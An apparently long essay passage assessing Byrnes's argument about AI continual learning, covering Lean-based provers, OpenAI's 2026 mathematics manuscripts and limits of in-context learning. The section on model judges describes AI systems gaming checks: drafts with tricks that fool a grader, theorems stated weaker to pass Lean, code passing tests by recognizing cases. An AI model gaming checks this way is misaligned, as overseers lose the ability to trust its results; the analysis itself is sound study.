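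Scaling could also bring about the transition. A larger model might judge ideas better and make better use of its own notes, and enough progress on both might complete the loop without a new method. Byrnes left room for something like this when he wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI's unreleased models might already be starting to develop all three ingredients. Scaling helps indirectly too, since algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing amounts of computation. (Whether it would make the transition gradual is a separate question.)

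The human example is also less clear-cut than it seems. Each brain may have no more computing power than in the Stone Age, but there are now billions more of them. The people who built nuclear weapons relied on writing, universities and governments that could pay for enormous projects. A small band of people with stone tools would probably never have built such weapons alone, however long they had.

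Humans supplied all of this themselves, which supports Byrnes's main point, but it also means that part of their progress was a kind of scaling. Farming fed more people, and some of them had time to discover things, including better ways to farm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar economic loop for AI, in which more capable models bring in money that pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. If population growth was part of humanity's autonomous learning, then computing power that an AI had earned and bought for itself should arguably count as part of the AI's. At AI companies, people still make the purchases, and most of the money comes from investors who expect future profits.

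### Where the learner ends

Whether "the same system" gets better depends on what one counts as the system. Byrnes counts groups, such as the locked-in mathematicians or a scientific community whose textbooks drop discredited ideas. No individual scientist lives through that whole process, since scientists die and their students start learning from the corrected books.

A lineage of AI models could work in the same way. One model does research, tests filter out its mistakes, and developers (or other AI systems) add the surviving results to the next model's training data. Each model stays frozen after training, but the lineage accumulates knowledge. If humans count as learning autonomously when their textbooks improve and their genome stays the same, then a lineage of models whose training data improves while its training code stays the same should count too.

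This complicates Byrnes's comparison. Among the human equivalents of automated AI research he lists "experimentally-optimized child-rearing", which he says early humans did not use to make themselves cleverer. He may be right about early humans, but people have since tried many ways of teaching children, and schools are surely part of why modern societies can build things their ancestors couldn't. Finding better ways to teach the next generation looks like autonomous learning in humans but like automated AI research in AI systems.

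A useful definition of the learner includes the models, their notes, their training code and the computers they run on, and excludes people. Treating a whole AI company as the learner would include its staff, and a group of human researchers with a library could learn without limit before anyone had built a computer. By that definition, the sharp left turn happened long ago and had nothing to do with AI.

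This boundary separates lineages by the source of their improvement. A lineage that retrains every year on newly published human writing gets better, but the new knowledge comes from people. A lineage that finds better ways to train on the same text improves without new data, though perhaps only until it has extracted everything useful from that text. A lineage runs the learning loop if it retrains on discoveries that it has made and checked itself, and if those discoveries lead it to others.

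So Byrnes's distinction between improvement from outside and improvement from within still holds. The distinction between improving a system and improving its successor matters less than his comparison suggests, although it has practical consequences. Developers can test each frozen model in a lineage before they use it, while a system that learns continuously has no natural stopping point for testing.

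One way to test for improvement from within would be to see whether the lineage kept getting better after people stopped choosing the problems, judging the results and supplying new text. Neither company's figures come from such a test. OpenAI's staff still choose the priorities and judge the results, and Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude works without people.

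## Selecting ideas without an answer key

A lineage of AI models can build on its own discoveries only if something removes the wrong ones. In mathematics, a computer program can do much of this filtering. Law, strategy and philosophy have no such program, so a model working in those fields has to rely on people, another model or its own judgment.

### Training on proofs that a program accepts

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A small part of its code, the kernel, checks them using basic axioms of logic, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says Lean can play the same part in mathematics that the rules of chess played in AlphaZero's training, because it can check any number of attempts without human help.

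One early system of this kind was DeepMind's AlphaProof. Together with its companion AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Many later provers, including Goedel-Prover, learn by a method called expert iteration:

1. Developers collect theorems written in Lean, without proofs. Few existed, so Goedel-Prover's developers trained models to translate ordinary problems into Lean. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), this gave them 1.64 million statements.
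2. The model writes several candidate proofs of each theorem.
3. Lean accepts or rejects each candidate.
4. The accepted proofs join the training data, and further training makes the model more likely to write proofs like them.
5. The improved model tries again, including on theorems it failed to prove before.

*FormalML* (2025) describes one round in which two existing provers each wrote 8 candidate proofs for each of 88,174 problems and then trained on correct ones. Their single-attempt success rate rose by about 20%.

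In expert iteration, the model learns nothing from a theorem if every attempt to prove it fails. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 8 attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one proof. At 1% per attempt, the chance falls to 8%, and at one in 10,000 it is below 0.1%. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites Dong and Ma's finding that expert iteration alone soon plateaus for this reason.

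Developers have found ways to get training data from failed attempts. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the prover keeps revising its last failed proof until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out, and the successful repairs become training examples. The prover makes different mistakes as it improves, so the developers keep collecting new examples, which is a small case of self-generated distribution shift.

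Other developers use the result of Lean's check directly as the score in reinforcement learning. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), the model writes a group of proofs for the same theorem, and training favours the ones that Lean accepts. Suppose an accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0. If 3 of 24 proofs pass, the average is 0.125, so each accepted proof is 0.875 above average and each rejected one is 0.125 below. If all 24 pass or all 24 fail, every proof is average and the model learns nothing from the group. The developers therefore chose theorems that a model could prove in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts.

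These provers complete the whole learning loop within formal mathematics. The model generates proofs, Lean selects the valid ones, and training stores what worked in the model's weights. But people still supply most of the theorems, and Lean provides no test of whether a theorem is worth proving.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers extends the idea to problems that nobody has written in Lean. The model reasons at length and gives an answer, and a program checks it against the known one. For code, the program runs tests instead. Byrnes believes OpenAI trained o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, in roughly this way.

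Answer keys cover more subjects than Lean does, but they are a weaker check because they test only the final answer, while Lean checks every step. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest, with four options each. It will get another 20% right by luck, so half of the answers that training rewards will come from bad reasoning. Tests for code have a similar weakness, since a program can pass by recognizing the test cases without solving the general problem.

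An answer key also requires someone to know the answer, or at least to have written tests for it, so developers can't use this kind of training to judge a new idea directly. They hope that the habits a model learns on solved problems will carry over to unsolved ones.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

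Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the claims a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 156 of the problems (42%) came with a complete Lean proof, and about 216 did not. All ten results in OpenAI's previous collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had Lean proofs.

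The unchecked part soon needed corrections. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

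The same thing could happen on a larger scale. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, a question that had been open for decades. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, the proof fails. When manuscripts build on each other, one error in a result that others rely on can matter more than several errors elsewhere.

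Outside verification is uneven. The best-supported major result is the model's proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI replicated the Lean check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a trick is unlikely. This result was atypical, though. OpenAI said it had not used its standard procedure, and people edited the text.

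News reports disagree about whether the independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted backed its results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since the release was far too large for a small group to check quickly.

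Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean check. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 29 November 2026) reported that these were still more than half of the total. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would help outsiders judge the model's ability to select ideas, especially if OpenAI included the incorrect proofs that the model had accepted as correct.

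### What a Lean check leaves open

A Lean check establishes that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they care about. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the October results.

In earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI published a proof in September in ordinary mathematical language with a Lean version. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, shows that the two versions contain different proofs. He told reporters that he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the Lean check probably confirms the result but not the written proof.

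Hansen also argues that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation into Lean, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. He shows that resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will stop. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular text correctly.

They did so for the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of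 the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

The hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because people had agreed on its formal statement long before the proof existed. OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is more contentious. The company said it had proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of another famous open problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description explicitly rules out. If this is right, Lean correctly verified the proof, but the theorem is weaker than the one the problem requires.

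### Using a model as the judge

Most questions in law, strategy or philosophy can't be stated formally enough for a computer to check the answer, as Lean does with mathematical proofs. Real-world results come late, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. People can grade answers, but slowly. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of olympiad proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

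Developers can use another model as the judge instead. They can train it to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or ask a language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. A model can also review and revise its own draft. Any of these can grade millions of answers at little cost. Developers can use the scores to select answers for training, just as they use Lean's results, but these judges make mistakes, and training rewards answers that exploit those mistakes.

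Suppose a model drafts several legal arguments and submits the one that a judge scores highest. Of the drafts it tends to write, 20% are good and 79% are mediocre. The remaining 1% are worthless but contain a trick that fools the judge, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the point. The judge gives mediocre drafts 5 out of 10, good ones 8, and those with a trick 10. The model therefore submits a worthless draft whenever it has written at least one.

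| Number of drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Chance that it is good | Chance that it contains the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 81% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 10.0 | 1% | 99% |

The judge helps a lot when it chooses among 10 drafts, but when it chooses among 500, its pick is worse than a random one. The winning draft's score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, so developers who watched only the scores would think the drafts were steadily improving. Training can have the same effect as choosing from more drafts, because each round makes high-scoring drafts more common. A trick that earns high scores can therefore start out rare and become common.

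As the learner improves, it produces more of the bad ideas that the judge can't recognize, so the judge's error rate rises. This is worse than having a loose judge that keeps a fixed share of bad ideas, because a judge that was strict enough at the start may not remain strict enough.

Developers can stop training before the model relies mostly on tricks that fool the judge, but this also limits how much the model can learn. They can retrain the judge on examples of the tricks, but someone has to spot them first. Or they can use several judges. This works well for Lean, because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written separately. Language models that have learned from much the same text probably share many blind spots, so a second model's approval is weaker evidence. A model that grades its own work has the same false beliefs when it grades as when it writes,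 though it may still catch a careless slip.

An automatic check can sometimes replace part of the judgment. For example, a program can look up whether a cited case exists, which rules out one kind of bad legal argument. It still takes judgment to decide whether the case supports the argument and whether the argument is any good.

Models can exploit formal proof checking too. If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, the easiest way to pass Lean's check is to state something simpler to prove. This is one reason to compare the theorem with a statement from an independent source, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did. The difference is that it is very hard to get an invalid proof past Lean, so people can concentrate on checking the statement, which is often short.

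### Whether the skill carries over

Developers might not need a good judge for every field if skill learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that this had happened to some extent, because models like o1 had improved at science and mathematics problems that were not in their training. He had also heard that these models had become slightly worse at poetry, but he wasn't sure how to interpret that.

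Proofs in ordinary language are an intermediate case. No program can mark them directly, but experts usually agree on whether a proof works. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without Lean, code or any other tool. Three former medallists gave its written proofs 35 of 42 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), an OpenAI researcher said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". He added that the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train an agent for general tasks and a model that came second in a programming contest.

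The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which may tell us more about its ability to select ideas than the five it solved. Two members of the team discussed the blank answer with Scientific American, which described it as a major step towards models that don't make things up. A model that could generate proofs but not judge them would presumably have written a plausible but wrong one. But one blank answer is weak evidence, and a model could also learn to give up on hard problems without being able to tell which of its proofs are wrong.

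These results show that a single training method can produce models that do well on quite different tasks. They don't show that skill carried over from tasks with a checker to tasks without one, because OpenAI has not explained how it trained the model. The model may have learned to write good proofs by practising on problems with known answers. Or another model may have graded its proofs during training, in which case the results would be evidence that model judges work.

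If Sutherland is right that most of the October manuscripts will hold up, the model can produce largely sound research mathematics even where no Lean proof accompanies the result. This would weaken Byrnes's claim in early 2025 that AI could not develop mathematics without proof assistants. But the model may have trained with Lean, and it is unclear how much of the final selection the model did and how much OpenAI's staff did.

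Law and strategy are further from mathematics than written proofs are from Lean. A direct test would take two copies of a model and train only one further on mathematics and code. Lawyers or military planners would then grade the work of both without knowing which copy produced it. They would need to look for substantive errors, since practice at careful reasoning could make a legal argument more orderly without making it more accurate. Forecasts would not need graders, because events eventually show whether they were right.

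### Discernment or borrowed judgment

Byrnes imagines a reader saying that language models obviously have discernment already, and he doesn't dispute it. A chatbot asked whether an idea is plausible will usually give a decent answer. In published examples of o1's reasoning, the model drops an explanation for a bug when it doesn't fit the error message and looks for another.

A sceptic could reply that these models' judgment comes from people. Their training text contains many examples of experts assessing ideas and correcting themselves, and a model could imitate that judgment without being able to extend it. It would then judge well where people had already formed sensible opinions, but badly where nobody had considered the right idea. Training a second model to imitate people's preferences would not help, because its judgment would come from the same people.

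Mathematics now provides evidence against the strongest version of this view. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who describes the zeta result as one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the Riemann hypothesis. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed it was true, so a model that merely repeated expert opinion would have had no reason to look for a disproof. Experts had only begun to examine the disproof when Hindustan Times reported on it.

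Even so, a model that goes beyond human judgment in mathematics may be unable to do so in moral philosophy, where nobody can check an argument line by line like a proof. Even if it could, people would have trouble telling its insights from its mistakes.

Even in mathematics, there is better evidence that models can recognize what is true than what is important or clear. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent solutions to the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems produced that ranking. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also chose some of its own problems, and the company did not answer Scientific American's question about this. The writing was also uneven. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's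 work better.

OpenAI's explanation of its Navier–Stokes proof may also be wrong. The company linked the proof to a method that two Spanish mathematicians developed, but several groups of experts have since concluded that the proof probably works differently, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*. Lean can't check explanations of why a proof works, which researchers need if they want to build on it.

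Byrnes's criticism of early 2025 models was narrower than the sceptic's. He accepted that they could notice when an idea made no sense, but said noticing did not change what they permanently knew. A model with frozen weights could make the same mistake in its next conversation.

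## Learning in the context window while the weights stay fixed

A model with fixed weights can avoid repeating a mistake if its context window contains a note about it. Developers already give models notes like this, and some people think better notes could be enough for most continual learning. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks notes can give a model new facts but not new ways of thinking, which he says have to be in the weights.

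### What a deployed model can keep

Within one conversation, a model can pick up a pattern from examples. If a user shows it ten phrases in a private shorthand with their translations, it can often translate an eleventh. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model loses the shorthand once the examples leave the context window.

Developers work around the limits of the context window by storing text. When a long task fills the window, the model can write a summary and continue from it. The model can also save short memories, which the software loads at the start of every session, and longer documents, which the model searches when it needs them. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), a model studies unfamiliar material and writes a short file of "skills", which the software then adds to the context window ahead of later tasks.

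All of these methods work by putting text back into the window, where the same weights process it.

### The case for better notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, makes the optimistic case. It assumes that nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights on the job, and examines how well long context windows and good notes could work instead. After each task, the model would write a few memories to keep permanently in its context window, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and save detailed documentation to disk.

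The essay roughly estimates how long the space for memories would last. Suppose the window holds 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and a task needs 500,000 of them, leaving 500,000 for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill that space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the developers would have released a better model, which would take over the memories, compress them and continue.

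Systems in which a model writes notes for fresh copies of itself already exist but don't work very well. The author thinks this is because good notes are hard to write. The model has to distinguish what it learned during the current task from what a fresh copy would already know, then guess how that copy will react to the note. Reading notes also takes skill, and the author finds that one model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up memories unrelated to the conversation.

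The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning. A model would finish a task and write notes, and fresh copies would attempt other tasks using those notes. Training would reward the combined performance, minus a small penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore a note. The author describes this as an untested sketch.

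The essay makes a good case that a model could learn a particular job this way, including the customer's preferences and the mistakes of previous months. But the calculation only covers storage, and a model may store a note that it can't use. The author also distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and expects real gains in intelligence only from the next generation of models. Developers produce those gains through the usual training, so on this account much of the improvement still comes from outside the system.

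### Byrnes on knowledge and information

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that discussions of continual learning had set the bar too low. He wrote that people who work on language models tend to treat the problem as losing track of information, so they propose longer context windows or better ways to look things up. His idea of knowledge also includes the connections between facts and the concepts that make the facts intelligible. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero after a million games and a person after 20 years in a new career. He says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

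Byrnes applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a description of future AI popularized by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He imagines sealing such a country off for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would emerge with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with very long context windows would not, because they could not make sense of a new science that existed only in their notes.

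One part of his argument concerns imitation. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text as its human writers did, and those writers were people who could learn. Could the model pick up their ability to learn along with everything else? Byrnes answers with a simpler learner, a deep Q network, which is a neural network that learns to play Atari video games by trial and error:

1. The network starts with random weights and improves at the game *Breakout* over a million rounds of learning.
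2. A second network, of the kind used for language models, trains on the record of all this until it can predict the learner's next move.
3. Developers freeze the second network and let it play by choosing the moves it predicts.

Byrnes accepts that the imitator may play about as well as the learner it watched, but he doubts that it would keep improving over the next 10 million moves, as the learner would. The learner improved because a program repeatedly changed its weights. To keep improving in the same way, the imitator, with its own weights fixed, would have to simulate another network and millions of changes to that network's weights.

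An ideal imitator could reproduce the behavior of a large learning algorithm that runs for millions of steps. Byrnes mentions Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program and would eventually find the one that produced the record of that behavior, but it needs an impossible amount of computation. Training a real imitator only finds the setting of its weights that comes closest, and Byrnes thinks no setting comes close to running such an algorithm for that long. He says the only practical way to find out what the algorithm would learn is to run it, which means no longer relying on imitation.

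This is persuasive about step-by-step simulation of a large learner, but it doesn't show that a frozen model can't learn in some other way. A model could improve through its notes without copying how a brain or a deep Q network learns. In the discussion that followed, Byrnes conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several claims. One was that models can't learn how to learn by imitation. A broader one was that no training, including reinforcement learning with checkable answers, can give a frozen model this ability. A third, which applies most directly to notes, was that models fail when their context is full of interrelated concepts that were absent from their training data.

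### The linear algebra textbooks

Byrnes imagines training a language model on text from which someone has removed all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes asks whether it could answer tricky questions that the books don't answer and develop the subject further.

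He strongly predicts that it could not. Concepts in linear algebra, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, are explained in terms of each other, so almost any sentence from the middle of a textbook is unintelligible to someone who doesn't already know some of them. A student gets past this over weeks or months because her brain changes as she studies, whereas the model's weights stay the same however many times it rereads a sentence.

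Byrnes thinks better notes would not help. If the student had her own finished notes at the start of the course, she would still need weeks to learn from them. Textbooks are already notes by people who understand the subject, and people still have to study them to learn it. He expects the model to fail just as badly with the notes Arthur Cayley wrote while inventing matrices in the nineteenth century.

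He says nobody has run the experiment, so he relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make sense if models could use only the concepts they were trained on. People who do very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also struggle with large private codebases whose parts depend on each other in unusual ways. All of this is consistent with his view, but also with the possibility that models are still poor at using long contexts and will get better.

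It is unclear how the mathematics from later in 2026 bears on this debate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude runs to 17 million lines, many times more than a window of 1 million tokens can hold. Claude presumably worked from stored files for much of it and built later steps on earlier ones. But Lean could reject any step that Claude had misunderstood, and a long proof may use few new concepts.

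### What one token can pass to the next

Byrnes's technical argument depends on how a language model chooses the next token. The model runs the text through a fixed series of layers, and one run is called a forward pass. GPT-1900, a small model trained on text from before 1900, has 34 layers, according to its model page, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token in the window, and the next layer combines these to produce its own.

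Information moves only upwards through the layers. When the network processes the 72nd token, its fourth layer can use the third layer's output for the 12th token but not the seventh layer's, even though the network has already computed both. One forward pass through 34 layers therefore allows only 34 successive steps, each building on the last, however long the text is.

Byrnes thinks this is too few for a subject like linear algebra. Many parts of the text can be processed in parallel, but some ideas have to be processed in order. In his view, no part of the network can start processing eigenvectors until an earlier layer has processed matrices and matrix multiplication. A model that learned these concepts in training has them in its weights and can recognize them at once, but a model that first encounters them in its context window has to rebuild them in every forward pass.

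A matrix that turns the vector (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*) will turn (1, 1) into (3, 3). This is the same vector stretched to three times its length, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix. The matrix turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which points in a different direction, so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector. A model whose training data never mentioned eigenvectors could check both cases by following written instructions, since each step needs only arithmetic.

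Checking a case is easier than seeing that eigenvectors would help with an unfamiliar problem. A model could replace every new term with its definition until only familiar terms remained, but this quickly becomes impractical. If each concept depends on three concepts from the level below, a concept ten levels up expands into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, familiar terms. People avoid this by treating "eigenvector" as a single idea. Discernment also depends on this ability, because nobody can judge whether a conjecture is plausible if they first have to unpack every word in it.

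### Whether written reasoning gets around the limit

One reader replied to Byrnes in detail, starting with the limit on serial steps. A model doesn't have to understand linear algebra in one forward pass, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Results from the last layer therefore return to the first, and a model with 34 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform 34,000 steps in sequence.

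Byrnes replied that everything the model writes is just more text. The textbooks and the model's reasoning together make up a longer textbook, and the model still has only one forward pass to understand it well enough to choose the next useful token. If the reasoning contains real progress on linear algebra, he expects that progress to be as unintelligible to the model on the next pass as the original books were.

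Each written token also carries little information. The last layer may produce thousands of numbers, but the model passes on only the one token it chooses. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits, equivalent to the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions. A long explanation carries far more, but the early layers still have to interpret it.

The reader answered this too. Software normally saves the activations from earlier tokens so that the network doesn't have to recalculate them. The reader argued that, for the next token, adding to these stored activations differs little in principle from changing the weights, since both are numbers that affect the result. Suppose the model writes a clear explanation of a matrix, suited to what it already knows. By the end of the explanation, the early layers might have formed a compact representation of the idea, which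 the model could use for later tokens without working through the textbook again.

Another participant questioned how much this helps, because the first layers can use only the stored activations from the first layers of earlier passes, which contain little beyond the individual words. The richest representations are in the last layers, and only the last layers of later passes can use them. The reader agreed with this but thought models might manage anyway.

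Finally, the reader argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write text for its own use. The model might learn to invent analogies that its own early layers can absorb, to try several explanations, and to notice when it has failed to understand something and look elsewhere. This could be messy and inefficient, as the human development of linear algebra was. Another participant added that as training tasks get longer, models come under more pressure to learn during the task. The reader accepted that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve them.

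Writing removes the limit on serial steps, and Byrnes accepts that a model with a context window can in principle carry out any computation. He compares this to following a machine's instructions without understanding what the machine does. He still claims that no possible text could explain eigenvectors within a single forward pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. He doesn't estimate how many layers an explanation would need. A model trained without linear algebra would still know arithmetic, geometry and ordinary algebra, so there might be few levels of new concepts to learn. The claim is more plausible for a whole new science, where each discovery would add another level.

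Some participants thought a different kind of network might avoid the problem by carrying a very large set of numbers from one step to the next and revising them as it went, much as training revises weights. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but does not expect training to find such a procedure, or the result to be affordable to run.

### Experiments on imitating a learner

Researchers have tried to build the kind of imitator that Byrnes considers impractical. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning programs improving at many versions of a task, then trained a network to predict the next action from the record so far. With its weights frozen, the network also improved over repeated attempts at new versions of the task. Laskin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a learning algorithm.

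Byrnes objects that the network could have learned something simpler. If the new tasks closely resemble the old ones, it may have learned good strategies from the records and then needed only a few attempts to find out which one applied. He compares this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game opponent, then using the same strategy to win in five minutes. The person who watched has learned how to beat that opponent, which is different from learning how to learn.

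A better test is whether the imitator surpasses the best performance in its training data. Byrnes suggests ending the training records well before the original program has finished improving. If the imitator has learned to learn, it should keep improving past that point and discover strategies that aren't in the records.

One reader thought that a later system, the General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agent (GLA), had already passed this test, because a graph showed it scoring far higher than the program it had imitated. But the graph covered only the first 31 attempts, and the training data probably included much later ones, made after the original program had improved. The reader agreed that he had misread the graph. GLA may still have transferred some ability to different tasks, though Byrnes found those results hard to interpret too.

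The same reader proposed OmniRL, which trained on many automatically generated problems and then adapted to unfamiliar ones. This is better evidence of general learning within the context window because the test problems differed more from the training problems. But the reader acknowledged that OmniRL did not beat good programs trained separately for each task, and that it works only where the possible situations and actions form a fixed list.

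In a tiny example built by another participant, a network learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among several slot machines with unknown odds. Its training examples lasted 50 rounds, but it continued to learn successfully up to round 100. The network did extend a learning procedure beyond the length of its training data, but this procedure is unusually easy to extend because it only has to track how many times each machine was tried and how much it paid out. A network can carry those few numbers in its activations, whereas a deep Q network learns by changing an enormous number of weights.

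None of these experiments clearly shows an imitator discovering a better strategy than any in its training data. But the experiments are small, and Byrnes infers failure partly from the fact that the papers don't report such a discovery, which he thinks researchers would have highlighted. His suspicion is reasonable, but the direct test would be much more convincing.

### Learning unfamiliar rules from text

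Language models can learn from their context, but in one benchmark they failed most of the tasks that required it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% in the hardest category, which included tasks such as inferring a law from experimental data.

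These scores probably make the models look worse at learning than they were. *From Context to Skills* explains that an answer to this kind of task counts only if it meets every one of the experts' criteria. The average task in *CL-bench* had about 17 criteria, and a model that met each one 90% of the time, with independent failures, would solve only about 17% of such tasks. Developers have also released much stronger models since GPT-5.1. But Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from models ignoring the context, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on notes.

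Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use what they learn in context. They placed common words on a hidden grid and gave the model a long list of the words in the order a random walk visited them. After enough of the list, the activations in four openly available models came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words represented in similar ways. The models could continue the walk correctly, but they often failed when the list was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, even though their activations mirrored the grid just as well.

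In a second task, the researchers gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to another word. Accuracy reached about 40% on a 16-word grid and was mostly poor on other layouts. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75% on the 16-word grid. Leading commercial models that reason at length used the hidden structure better, but still not reliably.

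This result gives some support to each side. The models formed a new representation in their activations and then mostly failed to use it, which is close to what Byrnes would predict. But they did much better when the researchers wrote out the same structure plainly, as a good note would. A model learning on its own would have to recognize the structure and write that note itself.

Models do better in some tests with invented languages. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models followed unfamiliar rules, and that a search of eight popular collections of training text found no direct copies of the distinctive prompts or answers. One rule contained about 17 instructions, and only one of them matched anything in the collections, as a paraphrase. This is good evidence against simple copying. But the models already knew about grammar and word order, so they could follow the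 rules without forming new concepts that build on one another.

Byrnes would describe much of what models do in this way. One reader objected that if Byrnes had made his argument ten years earlier, it would have ruled out models doing tasks that take a human expert eight hours, since the expert has to learn an unfamiliar codebase along the way. Byrnes replied that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new, by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but the reply makes his view hard to test on ordinary models, because their training data covers so much that almost any success could count as recombination.

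### Models trained only on old text

Historical models, which are trained only on text from before a certain year, avoid this difficulty. They can't already know a field invented after that year, as long as no later text slips into the training data. Developers have recently built several. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained one with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

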